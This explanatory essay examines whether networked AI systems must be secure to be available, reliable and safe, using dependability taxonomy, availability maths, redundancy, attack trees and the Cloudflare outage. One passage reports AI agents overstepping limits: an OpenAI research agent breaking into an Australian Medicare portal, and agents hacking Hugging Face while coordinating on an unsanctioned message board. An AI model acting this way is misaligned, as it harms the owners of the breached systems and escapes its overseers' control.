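# Security of networked AI systems as a condition for availability, reliability and safety

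## What availability, reliability, safety and security mean

Security of networked AI systems means protecting AI models, and the software, data and connections around them, against unauthorised access or interference. Hospitals, factories and transport operators now connect such systems to their other computers. They also want the systems to be ready when someone needs them (availability), keep working correctly (reliability) and do no unacceptable harm (safety). People in engineering and AI policy often claim that security is a condition for the other three, because a system that normally behaves well may stop doing so when someone attacks it or an outside disturbance reaches it by accident. How far this claim holds depends a good deal on what the four words mean, and people use them loosely.

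### Dependability, and what security adds

Much of the shared vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. The paper was an attempt to set out a minimum consensus between specialists in system failures and specialists in intrusions, who had worked largely apart. It defines its umbrella term, *dependability*, as the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. Every real system fails sometimes, so the paper adds a more practical test, which is whether the system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. "Service" means the system's behaviour as its users perceive it, and a user may be another machine.

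Dependability has five attributes in this scheme. Availability is readiness for correct service. Reliability is continuity of correct service, which engineers state for a given period and set of conditions. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, and maintainability is how easily people can repair and modify it.

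Avižienis and colleagues call a failure "catastrophic" when its harm exceeds the benefit of the service by orders of magnitude, so a press that crushes one worker's finger might not qualify. The international safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, is stricter. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026), the standard calls something safe only if it poses no intolerable risk. The size of a risk depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and society's current values determine how much risk is tolerable. Engineers ordinarily use "safety" in a similar sense, to mean the absence of unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment.

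Confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure of information, is the one attribute of security that the dependability list lacks. Avižienis and colleagues define security as confidentiality, integrity and availability together, each understood in terms of authorisation. The system serves authorised actions, and nobody alters it or reads from it without permission.

Two of the three components of security are therefore also components of dependability, and this overlap can make the claim about security look stronger than it is. If security includes availability by definition, an intruder who shuts a service down has breached both, and "availability requires security" is partly true by definition. Evidence can count for or against the claim only if security means defence against unauthorised access or interference, and availability means the hours in which the service works. All these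 attributes are also matters of degree. No system is totally available, reliable, safe or secure, so the useful question is how much security a given level of safety or availability needs.

### From fault to error to failure

The same taxonomy distinguishes three terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A *failure* is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the established or suspected cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years, and an error can disappear without consequence, for instance when the software overwrites a bad value before anything uses it.

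In a hypothetical hospital, the emergency department uses a model to rank waiting patients by urgency based on their vital signs. Bedside monitors supply the vital signs, and interface software translates each monitor's format into the one the model expects. A technician adds a new type of monitor and swaps the heart rate and blood oxygen columns in the translation table. The swap is the fault, and it lies dormant until a nurse connects the first patient to one of the new monitors.

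This patient's heart is beating 96 times a minute and her oxygen saturation is 84%, which is dangerously low. The interface software now holds a record with the values swapped, showing a heart rate of 84 and an oxygen saturation of 96%. That record is the error. Both numbers look healthy, so a simple check for impossible values would not catch it. The interface fails when it delivers the incorrect record to its user, the model.

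For the model, the interface's failure is an external fault. An external fault can do damage only through an internal weakness, which Avižienis and colleagues call a *vulnerability*. Here the vulnerability is that nothing compares the incoming record with the monitor's own display. The model works as designed, but it computes a low urgency score because the numbers it receives look healthy. DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes the general problem that a prediction is only as good as the input data, and that bad data are hard to detect or remove in machine learning.

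The model puts the patient near the bottom of the list. This is a failure of the model and, in turn, a fault in the department that works from the list. If a nurse notices the patient struggling for breath and moves her up, the fault does not cause the department to fail. Otherwise the patient waits without treatment, and the department as a whole has failed.

The form of a failure matters as much as its cause. If the feed had stopped and the screen had shown a warning, the staff would have sorted patients by hand. The taxonomy calls this a signalled halt. The swapped columns produce an unsignalled content failure, which is much harder to catch. AI agents, systems that take actions through software tools over many steps, can turn a halt into an unsignalled content failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned the logs of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent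 system. In 26 of them, a model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced, so the user got what looked like a result from a run that had crashed.

After the first step, the hospital chain is the same whether someone swaps the columns by mistake or an intruder edits the translation table on purpose. The taxonomy calls the intruder's edit an attack, meaning a malicious external fault.

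### Putting a number on availability

Engineers usually express availability as a share of time:

availability = mean time to failure / (mean time to failure + mean time to repair)

Mean time to failure is the average time a system delivers correct service before it fails. Mean time to repair is the average time from the failure until correct service returns. A server that runs for an average of 999 hours before failing and takes an average of one hour to restore has an availability of 999/1,000, or 99.9%. Availability improves when failures are less frequent or recovery is faster.

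A year has 8,760 hours, so 99.9% availability allows 8.76 hours of downtime a year. Each additional nine cuts the allowed downtime to a tenth. Google's *Availability Table* gives 52.6 minutes a year for 99.99% and a little over five minutes for 99.999%.

Commercial AI services have lately fallen short of 99.9% availability. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reported on its status page on 26 August 2026 that the interface other software uses to reach those models had been up for 99.46% of the previous 90 days. That is about 11.7 hours of downtime, compared with the 2.16 hours that 99.9% would have allowed. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) put the figure lower for the 90 days to late April, at around 99.05%, or roughly 20 hours of downtime, and called that substandard for business use.

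Availability and reliability can come apart even when both concern the same outages. Osmani (2025), in *Service Reliability Mathematics*, compares one outage of eight hours with 480 outages of one minute. The total downtime is identical, and the experience is not. A standard formula shows how large the gap can get. If failures strike at random at a constant average rate, the probability of running for a time *t* without any failure is

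R(t) = e^(−t / mean time to failure)

The server with 999 hours between failures and one hour of repair has a 98% chance of getting through a given day without interruption. A server that fails every 999 minutes on average and recovers in one minute also has 99.9% availability, but its chance of an uninterrupted day is about 24%. Someone who looks up a fact now and then would hardly notice the difference, but a task that must run for twelve hours without a break would often be interrupted on the second server.

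Measuring availability as a share of time is also crude for a service that is only partly down or whose load varies over the day. For such services, Google recommends measuring the share of operations that failed.

### Cases that pull the properties apart

A train that loses contact with its signalling system brakes to a stop, which keeps its passengers safe but makes the train unavailable. Designers call such a system *fail-safe* because it moves to a harmless state when something goes wrong. Avižienis and colleagues list availability and safety among the attributes that can conflict and force a trade-off. Wang and colleagues find the same conflict in AI agents, where stopping can preserve safety but prevent the agent from completing its task.

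An aircraft in flight has no such state to fall back on. If it loses control, it stops delivering its service and endangers everyone on board at the same time, so it is neither available nor safe. An interruption is mostly an inconvenience for the train, but the aircraft's control system must keep running for the aircraft to be safe, so anything that can interrupt it, including an attacker, threatens lives. Much of the later argument about security depends on which of these two situations a given AI system is in.

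The 2004 definitions treat availability as readiness for *correct* service, so any period of incorrect service counts as an outage, even if the system responds promptly. The triage model in the invented hospital gave wrong answers without ever going offline, and a dashboard would have shown 100% uptime throughout. Published uptime figures therefore measure something weaker than availability in this strict sense.

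The strict sense of reliability requires somebody to decide what counts as correct, which is difficult for AI. In conventional software, a failure is a violation of a written specification. Language models have no such explicit specification, as *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, and one user may accept what another calls a failure. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) ranks cases by how hard it is to judge correctness. Anyone can see how a coin landed, and engineers judge safety software against a specified function. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, needs reference labels, and the people who supply them make mistakes. Judging an autonomous vehicle may require an expert to reconstruct the event. Language models are harder to judge than any of these, so a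 reliability figure for one is hard to interpret until its publisher has said what was counted as a failure.

Finally, a system can be available and reliable yet fail to keep data confidential. A hospital database may answer every query correctly, without an outage, while an intruder copies the records. Whether the leak is also a safety failure depends on how safety is defined. Nobody has been physically injured, but Wang and colleagues define safety for agents as staying within authorised limits or stopping safely, and they count an unauthorised disclosure as a safety failure regardless of the agent's final answer.

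### Two senses of "safety"

In engineering, *functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. A typical example is an interlock that cuts the power when a worker opens a machine's guard. KANBrief's *Proven knowledge in new industrial security specifications* (2023), from German occupational safety, describes such components as protecting workers, for example by keeping them away from hazardous parts of machinery. Such a safety function is narrow and specified in writing, so engineers can estimate the probability that it fails dangerously when it is needed.

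DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project for guidance on functional safety and AI, distinguishes several ways AI and safety functions can be combined. A model may be part of the safety function, as when image recognition determines whether to stop a press. A conventional safety function may guard a system that uses AI, such as a robot inside an interlocked cage. Or engineers may use AI to design and check safety functions that contain no AI. A corrupted model is most directly dangerous in the first case, because there may be no other safeguard for the worker if the model fails to stop the press.

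*AI safety* is the broader aim that an AI system should not cause unintended harm through its own behaviour. The term spread from the mid-2000s in debates about whether people could control hypothetical machines with general intelligence, and researchers later extended it to accidents in existing systems. Functional safety concerns whether a system performs its specified function. AI safety also covers the possibility that the specification is wrong, or that training has produced a system that pursues something other than what its developers intended. For example, a triage model could meet its specification and still underrate how urgently one group of patients needs care, because its training data underrated it too.

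### AI safety and AI security

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two fields by intent. It defines AI safety as avoiding *unintended* harmful outcomes despite uncertainty in inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. AI security is resilience against *intentional* attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, so that confidentiality, integrity and availability are preserved. An X-ray classifier that misreads an image because of an artefact has a safety problem, while one whose training data someone has seeded with false examples to skew the diagnoses has a security problem.

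They explain why the division matters with an example from communications. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message by a public rule. Bob repeats the computation, and if noise has altered the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. The checksum is useless against Eve, who changes the message deliberately, because she can compute a new checksum for her version. To detect her changes, Alice and Bob need a code that depends on a secret key. The best reason for distinguishing the two words is that a defence that works well against accidents may give no protection against an adversary.

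The distinction between safety and security is unclear in several places, some of which Lin and colleagues acknowledge. They class a chatbot's wrong medical advice as a safety problem and a deliberate bypass of its filters as a security problem, but they note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety matter. Prompt injection, in which someone writes text into material that a language model reads so that the model will follow it as an instruction, is also hard to classify. Lin and colleagues treat this intentional attack as a security matter, but they trace a model's susceptibility to it partly to an "overly trusting nature", an unintentional weakness that they class as a safety flaw.

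Intent is also hard to use in practice for sorting incidents as they happen, because the people who must respond often do not know it. When the triage list goes wrong, hospital staff cannot tell whether a careless technician or an intruder caused the error, and they have to protect patients before they find out. Intent is still a good guide for choosing defences in advance.

Other writers draw the boundary between safety and security differently. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) treats security as one part of safety, which covers unacceptable outcomes "whether accidental or adversarial". Singhal thinks that distinguishing the two by intent leaves deeper differences implicit. In Singhal's account, safety is judged by the risk that a society will tolerate across a whole system and its users, whereas security is judged by a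 policy that the system's owner writes, often for a single component. This contrast doesn't always hold, as Singhal partly concedes, because engineers can secure whole systems too. But it does show that an owner can enforce a policy perfectly and still run a dangerous system. The United Kingdom also changed terms in 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and turned it towards national security and crime.

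The German word *Sicherheit* means both safety and security. DIN and DKE warn that even the narrower term *IT-Sicherheit* is ambiguous, and their description of the discipline covers operating errors, technical failure and intentional manipulation. An adjective can make the meaning clear, as in *funktionale Sicherheit*, which appears in the German title of DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the national edition of an international report on functional safety and AI. Without an adjective, a translator has to work out from context whether a German requirement for *Sicherheit* concerns accidents, attackers or both.

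### What makes an AI component "networked"

An AI component is a model or software built around one. It is networked if it exchanges data or commands with other systems, whether over the internet, a hospital's internal network or a cable to a machine controller. DIN and DKE similarly distinguish between *closed* and *open* IT systems. A closed system comes from one source, occupies one place and is incompatible with other products. An open system is networked, physically distributed and ready to exchange information using common standards, and usually nobody administers all of it centrally.

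A language model that runs on a laptop with its connections switched off is not networked, but it becomes networked when its user lets it fetch web pages. Agents are networked almost by nature. Ghosh and colleagues describe them as compositions of language models, coordinating software, memory, tools and outside data sources, with decisions spread across all of these. The triage model is much simpler, with one feed coming in and one list going out, but a mistake in another department's software still caused a fault in the model through that feed.

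## How a deliberate attack differs from an accidental fault

The triage model ranks the same patient too low whether a careless technician or an intruder swaps the columns in the hospital's translation table. The cause still matters because it determines how often such a fault will occur, when, and whether it will return in another form after somebody repairs it.

### Sorting faults by origin and intent

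Avižienis and colleagues classify faults using eight questions, each with two possible answers. Some concern the fault's physical character, such as whether it affects hardware or software. Three help distinguish attacks from accidents: whether the fault arose inside or outside the system, whether the person responsible meant to do harm, and whether that person acted deliberately. The answers allow 256 combinations, but most make no sense. For example, a fault caused by a cosmic ray has no human objective behind it. Their 2004 paper lists 31 combinations as likely.

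Many harmful acts are deliberate but well meant. For example, a programmer may leave out a check to keep a program fast, or an operator may break a procedure to deal with an emergency without realising what damage could follow. Avižienis and colleagues call these deliberate, non-malicious faults and distinguish them from mistakes, which are unintended actions. They observe that people often recognise a bad decision as a fault only after the system has failed.

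Malicious faults can also arise on either side of the system's boundary. Most attackers work from outside, but a programmer can hide a logic bomb, code that does damage when some condition is met, in a product. An *exploit*, the script an intruder uses to get into a system, typically relies on a vulnerability left by a programming mistake, such as failing to check the limits of an area of memory. A typical break-in therefore combines a malicious fault with an accidental one. Avižienis and colleagues compare it to electrical interference entering a device that lacks shielding. Removing accidental faults also leaves attackers fewer vulnerabilities to exploit.

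Some cases are harder to classify. Ransomware is software that encrypts a computer's files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them. *If It Is Not Secure, It Is Not Safe*, StJohn-Green's paper on industrial control systems, describes how ransomware meant for personal computers can spread to the machines that run a plant. This is a malicious external fault because the criminals had a malicious objective, even though they never chose the factory and may not know that it exists. For the factory's owner, it is more like bad weather. A maker of cardboard boxes may be right that nobody has a motive to attack it and still lose a week's production.

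Overload is another case that can be hard to classify. Suppose an analyst at the hospital writes a program that sends thousands of old cases to the triage model overnight, for a report. The server cannot keep up, and requests from the emergency department go unanswered. If the analyst mistyped the pause between requests, she made a mistake. If she removed the pause so that the report would be ready by morning, the fault was deliberate but not malicious. If a vandal sent the requests to block the department's access, it would be *denial of service*, which means deliberately making a service unusable by exhausting its capacity or crashing it. A limit on requests from any one sender would protect the department from the analyst's program and from a vandal with one computer. But the vandal might respond to the limit by using a thousand computers, which the analyst would not do.

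The taxonomy fits worst when an AI agent breaks into a system that no person told it to attack. In June 2026 a research team at OpenAI set an agent to study public spending on medicines. According to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, the agent tried different techniques until it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened public and non-public files, though according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), investigators did not believe it had reached personal information. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that its models accessed government sites in unauthorised ways during internal training and evaluation. In July, OpenAI agents also hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face over several days, coordinating on an unsanctioned message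 board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Avižienis and colleagues allowed that an intruder might be a machine, but they had malicious software in mind, and they define every intruder as malicious. OpenAI's researchers did not want to harm Medicare, and nothing published about the case shows that the agent was trying to do harm either. The closest class of fault is the deliberate, non-malicious one, in which an operator breaks a rule to get a job done, but that class was designed for people. OpenAI has promised to work on AI cyber behaviour "whether malicious or unintentional", but neither word fits the Medicare case well.

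People can disagree even about whether access was authorized. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not consider a fourth Australian incident serious enough to disclose, because the agent's activity seemed consistent with public access.

Like a human hacker, the agent tried another technique when one failed, so the people who run such a portal need the same defences against both. When they choose a defence, it is more useful to know whether the source of a fault adapts than whether anyone intended harm.

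### Why reliability figures do not carry over to attackers

Engineers base reliability figures on records of how often a type of valve or sensor has failed, and they assume that the next one will behave like the others. According to StJohn-Green, this approach takes for granted that an industrial plant and its control system do not change materially over time, that components fail independently and at random in ways engineers broadly understand, and that the people who operate the plant are honest and well-intentioned.

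An attacker can break all of these assumptions at once. StJohn-Green's example is an attack that commands pumps to set up oscillations while the sensors give false readings. An analyst modelling random failures would leave this case out, because several pumps and sensors are extremely unlikely to go wrong together in just the combination that does damage. An attacker who controls the network can cause that combination deliberately. Attackers can also add components that the designers never included. For example, someone who plugs in a cheap USB device may give the plant a wireless connection to the outside world, and tables of failure rates don't cover a device that was not in the design.

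The frequency of attacks can also change much faster than the frequency of breakdowns. A valve wears out over years, but software that nobody knew how to break into may become easy to break into in an afternoon, without any change to its code, when someone finds a flaw and publishes a script. Engineers have little shared history to help them anticipate this. StJohn-Green points out that accident investigators publish what they learn, whereas software vendors often keep flaws secret until they have a remedy, because publication would also help attackers. He concludes that an organisation cannot rely only on scheduled security assessments and must be able to recognise when the last one is no longer valid.

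An attacker can also choose when the system fails. Random failures happen on quiet nights as well as busy afternoons, and losing the triage model for twenty minutes at four in the morning may affect nobody. Someone who wants to hurt the hospital can wait for a motorway pile-up and cause the same outage then. An availability of 99.9% is an average over the year, so both outages lower it by the same amount.

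Reliability figures still predict how often valves wear out, whether or not anyone attacks the plant. But they leave out attacks, so a reader who takes them for the total risk will underestimate it, and cannot work out from the figures by how much.

### Two channels and a shared cause

The gap is widest where engineers rely on redundancy, meaning two or more components that can each do the same job. Take a storage tank with two automatic shut-off channels, either of which can stop the inflow if the tank gets too full. Each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the tank needs the channel to act. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both fail on the same demand is

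0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Two mediocre components have produced an excellent one, and this multiplication is the reason redundancy is so popular.

In practice, the channels may share a power supply, a design mistake or a technician who calibrates both of them wrongly on the same morning. Engineers call the result a *common-cause failure*: one cause disables several components that they were counting on to fail independently. Suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have such a shared cause, which disables both channels together. The probability that both fail becomes

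(0.05 × 0.001) + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.000051

or about 5 in 100,000. A modest 5% has made the pair some fifty times worse than the simple multiplication suggested. The shared causes now account for about 98% of the double failures, so a third channel of the same type, exposed to the same shared causes, would improve almost nothing. Engineers do better to reduce what the channels have in common, for instance by buying them from different manufacturers.

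Suppose both channels run the same software and one exploit can disable it. The two channels then fail together as often as somebody uses that exploit successfully, and neither the figure of once in 1,000 demands nor the 5% affects that rate.

The attacker can also produce the demand. If the tank's ordinary controls let it overfill once in twenty years, independent channels would allow an overflow once in 20 million years, and channels with 5% shared causes would allow one in roughly 400,000 years. Both figures depend on a coincidence, because the controls and the shut-off channels have to fail at the same time. StJohn-Green imagines a disgruntled employee who wants a tank to overflow and who therefore has to compromise both the control system and the safety system. For someone who knows the equipment and can get to it, he considers this relatively simple. If such an attack succeeds once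 in fifty years, the tank overflows about once in fifty years. (The fifty is invented, and a real engineer would struggle to replace it with a better number.)

Redundancy still has some value against attackers. StJohn-Green recounts an attack on a Triconex safety system, an industrial controller that brings a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. Triconex controllers have triple redundancy, and the intruder apparently made a mistake that triggered the system's integrity checks, which revealed the intrusion. The incident is a good reason to have the checks, but it doesn't justify multiplying probabilities, since a more careful intruder might not have triggered the checks.

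Radpour (2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, and argues that researchers should judge an AI model that looks for laboratory hazards together with the person it assists. If the person misses 20% of hazards and a weak model misses 40%, Radpour calculates, by multiplying the two rates, that the pair misses only 8%.

The multiplication is valid only if the errors are uncorrelated. If the model misses every hazard that the person misses, the pair still misses 20%, and the model has added nothing. Radpour calls correlated errors the most dangerous regime, giving the example of people who defer uncritically to a model's wrong answers, but the paper's projected gains all assume uncorrelated errors. That assumption may be a fair approximation for tired researchers and a model that does not tire, but not for a saboteur, who can look for a hazard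 that both the researcher and the model overlook, or doctor the one document that both read.

### Fault trees and attack trees

Safety engineers usually do such calculations with a *fault tree*. They write the event they want to prevent, such as "the tank overflows", at the top and work down through the events that could cause it. They join events with an OR if any one of them is enough, and with an AND if all of them have to happen. They stop when they reach components for which they have failure data.

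For the tank, the level sensor might stick twice in a hundred years and the inlet valve might jam open three times. Either fault can start an overfill, so engineers add the two rates to get five in a hundred years, the once in twenty years used above. The tank overflows only if both shut-off channels also fail, so they multiply that rate by 0.000051, the probability that both fail. The result, about 2.5 in a million per year, is only as accurate as the data and the 5% estimate, but another engineer can check the source of each number.

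An *attack tree* has the same shape, with an attacker's goal at the top and the ways of achieving it below. To overflow the tank, an attacker might steal an engineer's password, infect the engineer's laptop or tamper with the software before the manufacturer delivers it. The diagram shows which single measure would block several routes. StJohn-Green warns, however, that nobody can demonstrate that an attack tree is complete. Its quality depends on the imagination of the people who draw it and their detailed knowledge of the system. Attackers will keep inventing techniques after it is finished, and the vendor's updates change the system it describes.

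Fault trees are incomplete too, because engineers overlook failures. Software also does not wear out at a steady rate like a valve, so the basic failure probabilities in a fault tree are unreliable for a program full of undiscovered mistakes. This narrows the difference between fault trees and attack trees, but an omission does more harm in an attack tree. A rare breakdown stays rare when engineers leave it out of a fault tree, and the total probability they calculate is only slightly too low. Attackers, however, look for undefended routes, and engineers will probably leave a route undefended if they omit it from the attack tree.

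### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

A large outage at Cloudflare shows how hard it is for the people running a failing system to tell an attack from an accidental fault. Cloudflare runs a network that stands between websites and their visitors, speeding up delivery and filtering out attacks. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score each request for how likely it is to have come from a program, and website owners can use the scores to block bots. The model depends on a *feature file*, a list of the individual traits it uses to make its prediction. Because the people who run bots keep changing their methods, a database query generates a new version of the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare distributes it across its whole network.

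At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare's engineers changed the permissions on that database so that each query would run under its user's own account, allowing limits and access rights to apply more precisely (Cloudflare, 2025). The change worked as intended, and users could now see the details of some underlying tables that the database had previously hidden from them. But the query behind the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying the database. It had previously returned only one set of columns, but now it also returned those of the underlying tables, which filled the feature file with duplicate rows.

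The software that read the file reserved memory for features in advance, so it had a fixed limit of 200. The model was using about 60, but the new file exceeded the limit. (Cloudflare also writes that the file doubled in size, which would bring the count to only about 120, and does not explain the discrepancy.) The programmers had not written code to handle this case, and the software crashed. Visitors to websites that depended on it got an error page.

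For customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software, nothing crashed, but every request got a bot score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots turned away real people. The same file had caused a visible halt in the newer version and an unsignalled content failure in the older one, like the hospital's swapped columns.

Cloudflare gives 11:20 as the start of the trouble in its text and 11:28 in its timeline. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors the internet from outside, puts it at about 11:30 in its *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025). The network then recovered, but failed again a few minutes later. Cloudflare's engineers were introducing the permission change gradually, so only some of the database's machines had it. Every five minutes the query ran on one of the database's machines and generated a good or bad file, depending on whether that machine had the change.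 The file then went out to the whole network. ThousandEyes saw the same test of the same service succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. Eventually every machine had the change, so every file was bad and the network stayed down.

Internal errors do not usually come and go like this, and Cloudflare's staff suspected an attack. In the internal chat, people worried that this was the next in a recent series of very large denial-of-service attacks known as Aisuru. Cloudflare's public status page had also gone down, which turned out to be a coincidence. Because the company hosts that page entirely outside its own network so that it will survive an outage, some of the team thought somebody might be attacking both.

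The suspicion was wrong but reasonable, because everything the engineers could see at that point was compatible with someone repeatedly starting and stopping an attack. They eventually found the cause by tracing the errors to the feature file. At 14:24 they stopped the system from generating new files, and by 14:30 they had distributed an earlier, good one, after which most traffic flowed normally. From 14:40 to 15:30, so many customers tried to log in to Cloudflare's control panel, and tried again when it did not respond, that they overloaded it. These were honest users doing what the hospital's analyst did, but for fifty minutes they had the same effect as a small denial-of-service attack. All systems were working again at 17:06.

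In the taxonomy's terms, the permission change was a deliberate, non-malicious fault, and the incomplete query was an old mistake that lay dormant until the change activated it. The bad file came from inside the company but outside the software that crashed, so whether it was an internal or an external fault depends on where one draws the boundary. The vulnerability was in that software, which could not handle a file that was too long.

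The outage was also a large-scale common-cause failure. ThousandEyes notes that a person's email, project management tool and customer database might all have failed together, with no visible connection between them. It lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the affected services, so a business that used one company's models as a backup for the other's had less redundancy that day than it thought.

Cloudflare's outage ended once engineers had restored the old file and stopped new ones, because the cause was a database query, which could not adapt to the fix. If an intruder had planted the file, Cloudflare would also have had to find out how the intruder got in, what else they had changed and whether they could do it again.

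### One check against accident and attack

The first remedy on Cloudflare's list was to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as it checks input from users. Programmers have long known not to trust what strangers send, so a careful program rejects ten thousand characters entered where a form expects a name. Cloudflare's programmers had not applied this caution to a file from their own database, since nobody at the company had a reason to send them a bad one.

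A size check protects against both accidents and attacks because it doesn't depend on who sent the file or why. StJohn-Green describes the closely related case of *buffer overflow*, in which a program receives more data than it has room for, nobody checks the amount, and the surplus overwrites an unrelated part of memory. Checking the length prevents this both when it would happen by accident, because two programmers have different ideas of how long a message may be, and when an attacker tries to exploit it deliberately.

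Cloudflare described in a 2026 follow-up how it had carried out the remedy. Its engineering rules now require every service to validate what it receives from other services. If the bot software gets a file it cannot read, it rejects the file and keeps using the last good one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If no good file is available, it lets traffic through without the full bot check, which engineers call failing open. Most configuration changes now reach the network in stages, and monitoring software reverses them if errors appear. The company believes that the same bad file would now affect at most a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. The reasoning applies beyond this incident, because another worldwide Cloudflare outage, on 5 December 2025, also came from code written on the assumption that its input would always be valid.

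Other defences work against only one kind of fault. A digital signature proves who produced a file and that nobody has altered it since, so it is a strong protection against an intruder who wants to substitute his own. It would not have helped on 18 November, because Cloudflare's own system had produced the oversized file and the signature would have been valid.

Several of the new measures are also weaker against an attacker than against an accident. A size check stops a file with too many features, but an intruder who knows the limit can supply 60 well-formed features that make the model overlook his bots. Failing open is sensible if the file breaks by chance, because a wave of bots is unlikely to arrive in the same few minutes. But an attacker who learns of the rule has a reason to break the file and send his bots straight afterwards. If the system keeps the old file when a new one is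 faulty, someone who can spoil every new version can keep the defence out of date while he changes his methods. Release in stages depends on a bad change causing visible errors while it affects only a few customers. An accidental fault often does that, but the author of a logic bomb can set it to stay harmless until the change has reached every machine.

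## Whether a system must be secure to be safe

If attackers can cause failures that engineers leave out of their figures, perhaps nobody should call a system safe until somebody has dealt with its attackers. People who hold this view often say "if it's not secure, it's not safe", a slogan that StJohn-Green credits to Robin Bloomfield and his team at Adelard, a safety consultancy. *Security-Informed Safety*, a workshop paper by Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), has the slogan as its subtitle but describes it as something that stakeholders "are beginning to argue", so the phrase may well be older than the paper. It has since appeared in official guidance, *Security-informed safety* (2023), from the United Kingdom's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA).

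### Reopening a safety case

The 2013 paper also offers a method that starts from a *safety case*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Railways, nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and military systems need one. Bloomfield and colleagues sketch a safety case for a device such as an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient at a set rate.

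The top claim, that the pump does its job properly and safely on the ward, divides into a claim about the present and one about the future. For the pump to be safe now, the nurses must know how to use it, somebody must have configured it correctly, and it must be equivalent to the specimen that engineers evaluated. That specimen must also be safe. For the pump to stay safe, it or the hospital must cope with later events, such as a component wearing out.

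Bloomfield and colleagues then consider what an attacker could do to each claim. The claim about configuration stays the same, but the hospital now has to control who can open the configuration tool, and perhaps have a second person check the settings. The claim that the pump on the ward is equivalent to the evaluated one is already hard to support when a manufacturer makes small software changes, and now someone in the supply chain may also have tampered with the pump. Even the evidence becomes doubtful, because an attacker could compromise a software tool so that it inserts malicious code or fails to report a flaw.

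The claim about the future changes most, because attackers improve while the pump's protection stays the same. The hospital may therefore have to replace a pump that still works. The case also needs new claims, for example that the pump doesn't leak information that would help someone attack it, and that nobody can use it to attack other equipment.

The hazards stay the same. An overdose is equally harmful whoever causes it, but engineers may have to change their estimate of how likely it is. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a significant portion of the safety case must deal with security explicitly, and that this will sometimes require substantial design changes.

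This outline shows where to look for ways an attacker could overturn a safety case, but the device is imagined, so it doesn't show how often that would happen to a real one. Engineers have been slow to make this approach routine. *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, still found little guidance on how to structure a joint argument for safety and security.

### The argument behind the slogan

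Written out in full, the argument for the slogan looks like this:

1. A safety claim assumes that components fail in known ways, that inputs are genuine and that operators are honest.
2. An attacker with access to the system can make those assumptions false.
3. A network gives access to people who are not on the site.
4. So a safety claim about a networked system is unsupported unless it comes with an argument about security.

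The assumptions in the first premise suit pipes and valves fairly well but software badly. Gernot Heiser, who works on secure operating systems, explains why in *No Safety without (Cyber-)Security!* (2020), on his blog microkerneldude. A software fault recurs whenever the same sequence of events does, so an attacker who knows the sequence can trigger it at will. Heiser's rule of thumb is that programmers leave one to five faults in every thousand lines of code, or about 0.3 if they are unusually careful. A modern pacemaker has a radio so that a doctor can adjust it without surgery, and its software can run to hundreds of thousands of lines. Even unusually careful programmers would leave about 30 faults in every 100,000 lines. Many will be harmless, but an attacker can use one fault to reach another.

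Some safety claims need none of these assumptions. For example, an earth bank around a storage tank contains a spill whether the tank leaked by itself or an intruder opened a valve. But the argument does apply to the failure probabilities that engineers quote for electronic controllers, and few modern plants could do without such controllers.

The book chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* uses the example of a chemical reactor that gives off heat to describe three things an attacker with access can do. The attacker can create a hazard by letting in too much of the reacting chemicals. The attacker can also make a known hazard more frequent. If engineers expected the reactor to overheat once a year and the attacker overheats it every day, the materials may wear out early and the safety analysis no longer holds. Finally, the attacker can disable the safeguard, for instance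 by blocking the temperature readings that should trigger a shutdown.

Sceptics reply that gaining access to a system falls far short of controlling it, and that hackers exaggerate. In 2013 Hugo Teso used a flight simulator to show how he could steer an airliner remotely with an Android phone. Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016), in a later article also called *Security-Informed Safety*, argue that a proper analysis would show that the simulation was unrealistic and that the hack would not work on certified flight systems. This supports the sceptics, but rebutting Teso requires analysing what an attacker could do to a real aircraft. According to the argument the sceptics dispute, a safety case needs that same kind of analysis.

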